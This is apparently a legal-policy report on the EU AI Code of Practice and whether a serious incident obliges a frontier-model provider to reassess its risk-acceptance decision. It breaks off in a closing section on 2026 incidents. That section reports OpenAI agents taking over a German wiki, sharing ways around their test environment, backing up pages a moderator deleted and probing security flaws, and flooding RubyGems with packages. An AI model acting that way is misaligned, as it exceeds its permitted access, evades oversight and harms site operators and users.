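# Revisiting systemic-risk acceptance decisions after a serious AI incident under the EU Code of Practice

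## The decision that a model's risk is acceptable, and the law behind it

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. One of its chapters covers general-purpose AI models, the kind that power ChatGPT and Claude. A company that puts one of the most capable of these models on the EU market must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, meaning the risks that it causes large-scale harm. Most of the leading developers have agreed to do this by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code, the company decides before release whether these risks are acceptable and explains why to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises such companies.

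The company bases this decision on tests, forecasts and assumptions about how people will use the model. A serious incident after release can prove some of them wrong. If criminals use the model to break into hospital networks, for example, the model may be more capable than the tests suggested, or its safeguards may be weaker than the company believed. It is then unclear whether the company must repeat its whole assessment, whether it must justify keeping the model on sale or may simply add safeguards, and how much evidence is needed to reverse the earlier decision. No single clause settles these points, so a reader has to piece the answers together from the Code, the Act, and what companies and the Commission have done after real incidents.

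### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A system is a finished product, such as software that scores applicants for credit, and whether it counts as high-risk depends on its use. A general-purpose model is a component of many such products, and its developer cannot list every use in advance, so the legal test for models is capability. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares the high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and the model to a powerful jet engine, which engineers can build into civilian and military machines.

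Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the businesses and users downstream of the model. Because the definition compares models with the most advanced ones, the standard should rise as the field advances. In practice, the amount of computation used in training serves as a rougher first measure. The compliance guide *EU AI Act* gives the threshold as more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

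The Code contains a list of four systemic risks that a provider must assess for every such model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

Providers have to look for further risks of their own, but these four are compulsory.

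### The four duties of Article 55(1)

Providers of models with systemic risk have four duties beyond those of other model providers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the full text. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, sale or use;
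- keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, together with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

The Act obliges a provider to assess and mitigate risks, but the word "acceptable" does not occur in these duties. The Code adds that the provider must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and hold the model back if it is not. Its drafters derive this step from Article 55(1). A provider outside the Code does not owe that decision in the same form, but it is hard to see how it could mitigate a risk without deciding at some point that the mitigation is enough.

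The duties rest on the provider, which is normally the original developer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, businesses that modify or fine-tune someone else's model do not automatically take on all of a provider's obligations. A developer that keeps a model in-house may still have these duties. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models used only for internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk.

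### What the Code is worth in law

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the Safety and Security chapter (hereafter "the Code") deals with systemic risk, and it is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

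The Code is voluntary. Providers that sign it, called Signatories, can use their adherence to it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The Commission promises Signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have if they showed compliance in other ways.

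Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states among its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, repeated the point a year later. Its recital 41 describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and as giving no presumption of conformity. Harmonised European standards do give that presumption, so a company that follows one counts as compliant, to the extent that the standard covers the obligation, unless someone shows otherwise. Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, providers may rely on a code only until such a standard exists. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and instead requires it to publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

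A Signatory could therefore make its acceptance determination exactly as the Code lays down and still breach Article 55. Departing from the Code does not by itself break the Act, but the Signatory loses the proof of compliance it chose to rely on.

The AI Office has a good deal of influence over what the Code means in practice. Signatories accept that they must read the Code in line with any guidance from the AI Office, which also chairs the Signatory Taskforce where they meet.

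### Who has signed, and from when the duties apply

A copy of the Commission's list from 9 September 2026 shows 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that may never build a model with systemic risk. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. An October 2026 news report, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), still named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

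A company that has not signed the Code has the same four duties. Unless it complies with a harmonised standard, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55(2), which the Commission assesses. xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta would have to do it for any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market. The Article contains no template for this. The Code may well become the point of comparison anyway. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may indicate where global expectations are heading.

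Three dates determine which duties applied to a given model when an incident occurred. The wording here follows artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025):

- From 2 August 2025 the duties apply, and every new model released from that day must comply.
- From 2 August 2026 the Commission can enforce them, with powers that range from requests for information to recalls and fines.
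- By 2 August 2027 providers must bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

For a year, providers of new models had to meet the duties, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. An incident from that year can show how a company handled its decision, but not how the Commission would have reacted with its full powers. The model's age also matters, because the provider of an older model may still be within the transition period. The Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act to December 2027 and August 2028, but the postponement described in its recitals concerns high-risk AI systems.

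### How a provider decides that the risk is acceptable

A Signatory starts with a Framework, a company-wide document on how it assesses, accepts and mitigates systemic risk. It must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The Framework contains the risk acceptance criteria, so the company sets these criteria before applying them to the model.

For each model, the Signatory then identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and starts again. The Code requires this full process at least once before the model goes on the market, and again afterwards under the conditions that Measure 7.6 sets.

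Measure 4.1 governs the determination itself. The main tool is the systemic risk tier, a level of risk that the provider defines chiefly by what the model can do. Samwald and colleagues attach three conditions to the tiers:

- They must be defined in terms of model capabilities, though the provider may add the model's propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways), risk estimates or other suitable metrics.
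- They must be measurable.
- At least one of them must lie above the level that the model has reached.

A provider may use criteria other than tiers only where tiers do not suit the risk, and never for the four compulsory risks. It must then describe how it uses these criteria to judge each risk and the overall risk, and justify why a model that meets them is acceptable.

Reaching a tier does not by itself make a model unacceptable. For each tier, the Framework must describe the mitigations the provider would need once a model reaches it. An acceptance determination can therefore rest on the claim that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, or on the claim that it can but safeguards will stop people (or the model itself) from doing it. An incident may refute one of these claims without affecting the other.

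Measure 4.1 does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. It gives no figure for a tolerable probability of disaster and no common scale of tiers, so each provider sets and justifies its own criteria, which critics see as a weakness. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that providers' own criteria still partly define compliance and frontier safety, and that providers do not have to disclose certain choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. The criticism is fair when it comes to comparing companies. It is less convincing about what the AI Office can see of any one company, since Signatories must justify their criteria in writing and give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework.

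The AI Office has also begun to narrow providers' choice in how they judge risk. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office discussed "marginal risk" clauses at the Taskforce meeting of 17 July 2026. These clauses let a provider judge its model by the risk it adds to what rival models already pose. The AI Office's position is that providers may use them only in exceptional circumstances and must meet strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

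When a provider applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin that is appropriate for the risk and takes account of three uncertainties. The source of the risk may change, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do (under-elicitation). And the mitigations may fail because someone circumvents them or switches them off. Samwald and colleagues also mention the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so a provider whose earlier forecasts were inaccurate has a reason to leave a larger margin.

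Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory may proceed with developing, using or selling a model only if it has determined that the model's risks are acceptable. The Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the Signatory itself, so a company's own experiments with an unreleased model may also require this determination.

### The reasons, and when they stop holding

The provider gives its reasons in the Model Report, a document about one model that it sends to the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The provider must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must describe how it made the decision to proceed, and whether outside evaluators or other external actors influenced that decision.

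The list of conditions matters most after an incident, because the company wrote down what would count against its own decision before it had anything to defend. If one of those conditions later occurs, the company can hardly argue that the event is irrelevant. If the list is vague, the AI Office has much less to hold the company to.

Signatories give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market, but the Code does not require them to wait for the office's approval before release. If the AI Office considers a Signatory to be acting in good faith, the Signatory may provide the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must then provide, without delay, an interim report with its reasons for proceeding.

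For example, a hypothetical provider tests its models for cyber offence on 100 simulated company networks and counts how many each model can take over without human help. It sets one tier, at 20 networks. If a model takes over fewer than 20, the provider considers the risk acceptable with routine monitoring of customers' use. If it takes over 20 or more, the provider will sell it only to vetted security firms, with a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks.

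The new model takes over 9 networks. The provider's engineers estimate that more skilful testing might have added 5, and that upgrades planned for the coming months might add another 3. Adding this safety margin of 8 gives 17, which is below 20, so the provider accepts the risk. In the Model Report, the provider gives this reasoning and states that it would no longer hold if a new version took over 12 or more networks (because 12 + 8 = 20), or if there were evidence that customers can evade the monitoring.

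Suppose that criminals then use the model to break into 30 real companies. The test result is still correct, since the model did take over 9 simulated networks, but the provider can no longer infer from it that the model poses little danger outside the test. If real networks are easier targets than the simulated ones, the provider needs a better test or a lower tier. If the criminals instead split their work into harmless-looking pieces that the monitoring missed, the second condition has come about, and the tier may still be sound.

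### Serious incidents and near misses

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
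- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad, since the model need not be the immediate cause.

The definition was evidently written for finished products, and it fits models less well. The European Commission (2025) quoted it in draft guidance on incident reporting, but that guidance expressly excludes reports about general-purpose models with systemic risk. The preamble to the Act provides the link to models. Under the European Commission's *Recital 115*, a provider must track and report a serious incident if the development or use of its model causes one despite its efforts to prevent it, so harm during development can also count.

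Cyberattacks raise a further difficulty. In Measure 9.3, Samwald and colleagues set deadlines for a first report, which run from the moment the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
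| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The Act's definition of a serious incident lists four results, and a cybersecurity breach is not one of them. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails if it conflicts with the Code's, so a provider could argue that a break-in without further damage is not a serious incident. But a theft of personal data may well infringe fundamental-rights law, and Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

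The Code's glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have materialised but did not. Near misses alone do not trigger the reporting deadlines, but they can still count against an acceptance determination, because Measure 7.6 lists them with serious incidents among the possible grounds for updating the Model Report. An attack that failed only because the victim was offline may reveal as much about a model's capabilities as one that succeeded.

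A serious incident and a systemic risk also differ in scale, since one death can be a serious incident but a systemic risk must be able to spread widely. An incident may therefore be grave and reportable without undermining the acceptance determination, while a near miss that harms no one may undermine it.

Outsiders rarely see the full determination. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so the public record of a decision is often a shortened one. Within that limit, the same three questions apply to every incident:

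1. What had the provider decided about the risk, and on what grounds?
2. Which of those grounds did the incident contradict?
3. What did the provider decide afterwards, and did it give new reasons or only add mitigations?

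## Does a serious incident oblige the provider to repeat the assessment?

A Signatory must take every serious incident into account, but it is less clear that each one obliges it to repeat the whole assessment. The answer depends on Measure 1.2 of the Code, which covers how a provider assesses its model over the model's lifetime, and Measure 7.6, which covers when it must update the Model Report. Measure 7.6 gives serious incidents as an example of a reason for updating. That example could plausibly be read as making a full reassessment compulsory after every incident, or only after one that undermines the provider's reasons for accepting the risk.

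### Continuous assessment and full reassessment

Under Measure 1.2, a provider assesses its model continuously. It runs light tests, often automated, at trigger points described in its Framework, such as a set date, an amount of training computation or a widening of access to the model. It also monitors the model on the market and takes into account relevant information about serious incidents. Depending on the results, it broadens or deepens its assessment, or carries out a full reassessment. It must also adjust its mitigations to the results and address serious incidents "as appropriate".

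A full reassessment, which repeats the whole process from risk identification onwards, is far more demanding. Its model evaluations must meet the standards in Appendix 3 of the Code, from which the light tests are exempt. Testers must use state-of-the-art techniques to draw out the model's capabilities, and must be at least as skilled as the attackers relevant to the risk. They must also check whether the mitigations withstand attack, and independent outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and test methods, so a reassessment that needs new tests will take weeks, and a provider has good reason not to start one lightly.

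After release, the provider must carry out a full reassessment whenever the conditions in the first or third paragraph of Measure 7.6 apply. The first paragraph covers a justification that no longer holds, and the third covers a six-monthly update for the provider's most capable models. In either case, the provider can no longer deepen its existing assessment instead.

### The test in Measure 7.6

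A Signatory must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions that the provider itself listed in the Model Report has come about;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (what its tools and settings enable it to do) have changed or will change materially;
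- the way people use the model, or build it into products, has changed or will change materially;
- serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar model have occurred;
- new developments materially weaken the earlier evaluations, materially improve on the methods behind them, or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

The criterion for reassessment is whether the provider's justification still holds, and a justification can fail even if the risk is still acceptable. The hypothetical provider in the previous section relied on its model's result of 9 simulated networks, against a limit of 20. If real networks are much easier targets, that result no longer supports the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. A better test might still show that the model is safe enough to sell, but the provider cannot know this until it runs that test, so it has to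 reassess.

The provider needs only reasonable grounds, which is less than proof. The duty depends on the grounds it has, whatever it concludes from them. For example, a company whose engineers have seen attackers evade its monitoring cannot avoid the duty by declining to discuss what this means for the Model Report. However, the Code's glossary does not define "reasonable grounds" or "materially", so the provider has to judge for itself how much damage to its justification is enough to trigger the duty.

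### Two readings of one example

On the automatic reading, a serious incident or near miss is itself a ground for updating the Model Report, so the provider must carry out a full reassessment whatever the event reveals. On the evidential reading, the incident must also give the provider reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risk has materially failed. Otherwise, the provider may investigate further or add a safeguard without repeating the full assessment.

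The two readings agree only on the clearest cases. The table applies both readings to the hypothetical provider, which relied on its test result and on routine monitoring of customers' use.

| Event | Automatic reading | Evidential reading |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker splits the work into harmless-looking pieces, evades the monitoring and disrupts a hospital | Full reassessment | Full reassessment, because a condition listed in the Model Report has come about |
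| A booking assistant built on the model loses an urgent referral and the patient dies | Full reassessment | Probably none, unless the error points to a systemic risk |
| The provider's monitoring stops an attack on a power grid just in time | Full reassessment | Probably none, if the monitoring worked as the provider had assumed |
| A rival's similar model comes close to shutting down a power grid | Full reassessment | Depends on whether the same thing could happen with the provider's own model |

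Companies may also dispute whether an event is a serious incident or a near miss, but the two readings differ even when everyone agrees that it is a serious incident.

### Arguments for the automatic reading

The wording gives this reading considerable support. Measure 7.6 lists examples of "such grounds", meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been undermined. One example is simply that incidents or near misses "have occurred". On this reading, a provider that knows of an incident has a reasonable ground.

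The example about incidents is the only one on the list without a threshold of its own. Changes in the model or its use must be material, and so must new doubts about the evaluations. The remaining example is a condition that the provider said in advance would invalidate its justification.

Measure 1.3, on the company's Framework, contains almost the same example but limits it to incidents "likely to indicate" that the risks of at least one model are not acceptable. When the same people wrote both clauses for the same document, lawyers usually presume that such a difference is deliberate. On that presumption, the drafters wanted incidents to count under Measure 7.6 without any further condition.

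The Code's purpose, which recital (i) makes the guide to interpretation, also supports treating a serious incident as an automatic trigger for repeating the assessment. Recital (g) also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet assess completely. A company whose model has just been involved in a serious incident has strong commercial reasons to conclude that its earlier reasoning still holds, and an automatic trigger would not leave that judgement to the company.

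It would also address the fact that a provider may not know at first what caused an incident. The provider's first report on a serious incident need not include a root cause analysis, which may come later. If the provider may wait for that analysis before deciding whether the incident has weakened its justification, the model could stay on the market for months based on reasoning that nobody has checked.

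### Arguments for the evidential reading

The examples in Measure 7.6 illustrate a general test, so it is natural to read them in light of it. If every incident counted regardless of significance, the clause would require updates even when nobody believes the incident has undermined the justification. The clause may omit "materially" simply because the opening sentence already contains it.

A stronger argument is that the example is extremely broad. It covers near misses as well as serious incidents, and it extends to similar models. A similar model is any general-purpose model that the provider can assume, from the information available to it, has materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. It may belong to a competitor, and it need not be a model with systemic risk. Attempts to misuse such models are bound to be common, and many failed attempts will meet the definition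 of a near miss.

Each of them would require a full reassessment under the automatic reading. If new tests take at least 20 business days and a relevant near miss happens somewhere in the industry every few weeks, a provider would start its next reassessment before finishing the last. Its safety staff would spend their time on events from which they would learn little.

The text does not support applying the automatic reading to serious incidents alone, with near misses triggering a reassessment only when they matter, because it mentions both in the same example and in the same terms. Anyone who wants to exclude trivial near misses needs a criterion, and the only one in the clause is whether the event has materially undermined the justification. That criterion would then have to apply to serious incidents too, as the evidential reading holds.

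Other measures also rely on the provider's judgement. Measure 1.2 expressly allows it to broaden or deepen its assessment in response to information about serious incidents. If every serious incident required a full reassessment, this option would be of little use for incidents, though the provider could still choose it after a light test or an incident involving a very different model. Measure 1.2 lists incidents alongside test results and monitoring as things to weigh, without suggesting that incidents are a special case.

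Under Measure 3.5, providers monitor their models on the market partly to find out whether the Model Report needs updating. One suggested method is to collect information about incidents that follow breaches of the model's rules of use. Under Measure 9.2, providers investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment". In both cases, the provider first finds out what happened and then decides what it means for the assessment.

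The comparison with Measure 1.3 is also weaker than it appears. A Framework applies to the whole company, and an incident with one model may have no bearing on the company's procedures, so the drafters had good reason to spell out the connection in Measure 1.3. Copying the phrase into Measure 7.6 would have raised the threshold, allowing a provider to ignore an incident that invalidated its reasoning as long as nothing suggested that the risk was unacceptable. The drafters may have left the phrase out to avoid this, without intending every incident to count.

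### The rule against needless duplication

Even when a full reassessment is compulsory, the provider does not have to repeat the parts of its earlier assessment that are "still appropriate" (Measure 1.2). Recital (c) presents the same rule as part of the principle of proportionality, under which the level of scrutiny should match the risk.

After an attack that evaded the monitoring, for example, the hypothetical provider would need to retest its safeguards, estimate the cyber risk again and decide again whether that risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It could probably keep its results on biological weapons, but it should check that the fault is confined to cyber risk. If the testers underestimated the model's hacking skills because they used weak prompts, and used equally weak prompts to test its knowledge of biology, the biology results are no longer appropriate either.

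This rule appears to favour the evidential reading, because it seems pointless to repeat an assessment that the incident leaves wholly sound. But it also weakens the main practical objection to the automatic reading, which is the work involved in repeating the assessment. After the patient's death listed in the table, the provider could in principle go through the steps, find that every part of its assessment is still appropriate, and finish quickly without running new tests. Those parts include the decision on whether the risks are acceptable, which the glossary defines as part of systemic risk assessment.

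For a minor incident, the provider does much the same thinking on either reading, so the dispute is mainly about whether the AI Office sees that reasoning without having to ask. On the automatic reading, the provider would have to update the Model Report, add a changelog explaining how and why the report has changed, and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. On the evidential reading, it may keep its conclusion in its own files until the AI Office asks for it.

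### How the clause changed during drafting

The chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's working groups published three drafts before the final text. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) would have required providers to revisit their risk assessments at least every six months, and sooner if they perceived a major change of circumstances or had any other reason to doubt their earlier results. The clause did not mention incidents. A separate measure would have required providers to report serious incidents and near misses to the AI Office and plan corrective measures in advance, but it did not link these reports to the reassessment.

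The same team's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept the six-monthly review and named serious incidents, involving the provider's own model or similar ones, as an example of a major change that called for an earlier review. It also proposed targets for providers to rerun all the evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier, and half of those relevant to lower tiers, every six months.

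The second draft appeared on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped such targets. Its general commitment required assessment "at appropriate points along the entire model lifecycle" and left the details to a separate document of measures. *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on this draft published on the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, welcomed one measure on considering past incidents as evidence and another on avoiding duplicated effort for models derived from earlier ones. In the final Code, the rule against duplication applies to every full reassessment.

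A comparison of the second draft with the final text shows four changes that matter here:

- **The test.** A provider had to act if it perceived a major change of circumstances or had major reasons to doubt its results. It must now act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined.
- **Near misses.** The second draft mentioned only serious incidents as an example, and the final text adds near misses.
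- **Similar models.** In its passage on evaluations, the second draft treated models as similar only if most AI safety researchers would expect them to have a very similar risk profile. The final definition requires only materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances.
- **The six-monthly review.** It applied to every model with systemic risk in use. It now applies only to a provider's most capable models on the market, and there are exceptions.

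A serious incident is nearly always a change of circumstances, so under the second draft a provider could do little more than argue that the change was not major. The test in the final version concerns the provider's reasons, which an incident may not affect. When the drafters changed the test, they also let many more events count as possible grounds. This makes most sense if they expected the new test to filter out the events that do not matter.

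The drafting history therefore gives the evidential reading some support, but not much. The chairs described their drafts as work in progress and warned readers of the second draft not to assume that anything in it was permanent. The wider list of events could also mean that they wanted more reassessments.

### The stronger reading, and what remains doubtful

The evidential reading is stronger because it gives effect to the opening sentence of Measure 7.6 and preserves the choice that Measure 1.2 gives the provider. It also handles near misses, which the automatic reading can handle only if the evidential test is added to it.

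Still, the drafters listed incidents as grounds for reassessment, so a provider that learns of a serious incident involving its own model should presume that its justification is in doubt. It then needs a specific reason to think the justification still holds, such as a finding that the harm was unrelated to the capabilities or safeguards it relied on. If it cannot establish the cause within a reasonable time, it can no longer vouch for those capabilities or safeguards, and the incident is probably a ground for reassessment. This version of the evidential reading also addresses the worry that a company might wait months for the results of its investigation before reassessing.

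Some assessment is compulsory after every serious incident, even if a full one is not. Under the Code's glossary, a serious incident is resolved only once the Signatory has adopted measures to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Until then, the Signatory must send the AI Office an updated report at least every four weeks. There is no equivalent rule for near misses.

The Code does not settle whether the provider must show that its justification still holds or the AI Office must show that it does not. It is also unclear whether a series of near misses can together undermine a justification that none of them would undermine alone. The better view is that they can, at least if the provider had estimated how often such events would happen and the estimate was too low. A provider may also know too little about a rival's model to tell whether the rival's incident could happen with its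 own. Whether it must repeat the assessment then depends largely on how thoroughly it is required to investigate.

Signatories must follow the AI Office's guidance when they interpret the Code, so guidance on these questions would settle them better than any argument from the wording. The office took a strict view of marginal-risk clauses in July 2026, and a company that relies on the most lenient version of the evidential reading risks a similar response.

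A provider can reduce the uncertainty by writing its own rule into its Framework. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template based mainly on the Code, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which has a separate section on Model Report updates. A provider could use that section to promise a full reassessment after any serious incident involving its own model and a short written review after a near miss elsewhere. Since Measure 1.2 requires Signatories to implement the processes in their Framework, a Signatory that broke such a promise would also be failing to follow the Code.

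### The six-monthly update

The third paragraph of Measure 7.6 requires a reassessment even if nothing has gone wrong. If a model is among a provider's most capable models on the market, the provider must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months. Measure 1.2 requires a full reassessment for this update too. A provider that wrongly dismissed an incident in March may therefore have to examine the same risks again by September.

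This safeguard has three exceptions. The provider need not send the update if:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report;
- the provider will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk that the provider has identified.

The exception for unchanged models is the most important one after an incident, because an incident often reveals an ability that the model had all along. If criminals discover in May that a model released in January can break into hospital networks, the provider has learned something new, but the model's capabilities are the same as before. On the wording of the exception, the provider can therefore skip the six-monthly update. Only the first paragraph of Measure 7.6, to which none of the exceptions applies,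 can then require a reassessment.

The exception for a coming successor could leave a similar gap. A provider about to launch a better model does not have to send a six-monthly update on the old one, even if customers will keep using it. The gap may be small in practice, because the provider has to assess the new model before release and may learn a lot about the old one by doing so.

An incident can, however, remove the exception for models that are similarly safe or safer. A provider may use a model as a safe reference only if there are no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. If an incident provides such grounds, the model can no longer serve as a reference. The provider then has six months to find another suitable reference for each model whose exemptions depended on the comparison, or to carry out the parts of the full assessment it had skipped for that model.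 This applies even to models that had no part in the incident.

### The separate review of the Framework

An incident may also cast doubt on the rules by which the company judges all its models. Measure 1.3 addresses this with a Framework assessment, which is separate from the reassessment of a model. A Signatory must carry one out every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the adequacy of its Framework, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. The narrower example of such grounds is an incident or near miss that is likely to indicate an unacceptable risk in at least one model.

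The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the provider considers whether its processes suit the systemic risks of its models, both as people use them now and as it expects people to use them over the next 12 months. For adherence, it records every departure from the Framework since the last assessment and the reasons for it. If there is a danger of further departures, it must draw up a plan to prevent them. It then updates the Framework as appropriate and without undue delay, explains the changes in a changelog, and gives the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of confirming it.

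The hypothetical provider might need either kind of review, or both. If attackers got through because staff had switched off monitoring for an important customer, the company did not follow its Framework, but the Framework may be sound. If real networks turn out to be far easier to attack than simulated ones, the limit of 20 networks may be wrong, which would also cast doubt on other models the company accepted under that limit.

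In the latter case, the order of the two reviews matters. A provider that reassesses the model first will compare it with a limit that the incident has shown to be faulty, and may accept the risk again for the same bad reason. Correcting the Framework before making the new acceptance determination would be more sensible. The Code does not prescribe this order, but it requires acceptance criteria to be appropriate, so a provider would find it hard to defend using a limit it already knows to be faulty.

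Because the two clauses have different thresholds, an incident can require a reassessment of the model without requiring a review of the Framework. This happens when the incident undermines the reasons for accepting one model but does not suggest that the risk of any model is unacceptable. The company may then wait until the annual assessment to review its Framework, unless it has other grounds to doubt the Framework.

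### The record of a decision not to reassess

If the evidential reading is right, some of the most important decisions after an incident will be decisions not to reassess. The Model Report won't record them, since the provider has concluded that it needs no update. Measure 10.1 partly fills this gap by requiring Signatories to keep track of how they manage systemic risk and of their "key decisions", so that they can show the AI Office on request that they have followed the Code.

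A decision that a serious incident does not undermine the justification is surely one of these. The provider makes it as part of the continuous assessment under Measure 1.2, and it determines whether a much larger process follows. The case is weaker for a minor near miss at another company, which staff might dismiss in a few minutes. A short log of such events would still be wise, especially if many small events could together become a ground for reassessment.

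The provider has to keep track of its key decisions, but Measure 10.1 expressly requires justifications only where the provider relies on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method. A provider could argue that a dated note reading "no reassessment needed" is enough, but such a note would do little to prove adherence, because the AI Office would want to know why the provider thought its justification still held after the incident. A useful record would name the parts of the justification that the incident might have affected, give the evidence that each still held, and identify the person who made the decision.

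Signatories need not keep this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. That makes it easier to reconstruct reasons after the event, so records from the time of the decision deserve more weight. It is also unclear how long signatories must keep those records. Measure 10.1 requires them to keep the model's technical documentation for at least ten years from the model's release, but does not clearly extend this to the record of key decisions. Measure 9.4 requires them to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

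After a serious incident, the provider must report what it has done or intends to do in response. If those steps do not include a reassessment, the AI Office can ask for the record. Near misses alone do not have to be reported, so the AI Office may never hear of one, and the provider's decision not to reassess may go unexamined unless a later incident gives the AI Office a reason to review it.

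## Which events count: the German wiki and RubyGems incidents

In the spring of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI (models that use tools to work through a task on their own) took over a German programming wiki and flooded RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Neither incident is proven to have done much damage, so it is doubtful that OpenAI had to report either as a serious incident. Both may still have given the company reason to reassess its models.

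### The German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant wiki for German-speaking programmers that anyone can edit. Simon Willison, a software developer, dates the agents' first test links, on another wiki, to 11 May 2026 and their first posts on DseWiki to 24 May. They stayed until 2 July. They used the site to store results, share links and answers with each other, and leave pointers for later agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that the researchers who uncovered the case counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents.

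Some agents also shared ways around the restrictions of their test environment. When a moderator deleted their pages, the agents reportedly created backups, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. A few agents tried to exploit security flaws in the site. OpenAI objected to calling any of this hacking.

TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. The researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale Collective, published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and called it misalignment, meaning that the models had acted against their developer's intentions. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leadership knew about the incident weeks before the company said anything. It is unclear how the leadership found out, since TNW credits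 the discovery to the outside researchers.

### RubyGems

RubyGems hosts packages of reusable code for the programming language Ruby. On 11 May, agents began opening accounts there every two to three minutes, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI AI agents were linked to a cyberattack on RubyGems*. They uploaded more than 2,000 packages within two days, and RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days. Existing users could still install and publish packages. OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* found no sign that the attack had compromised any existing package.

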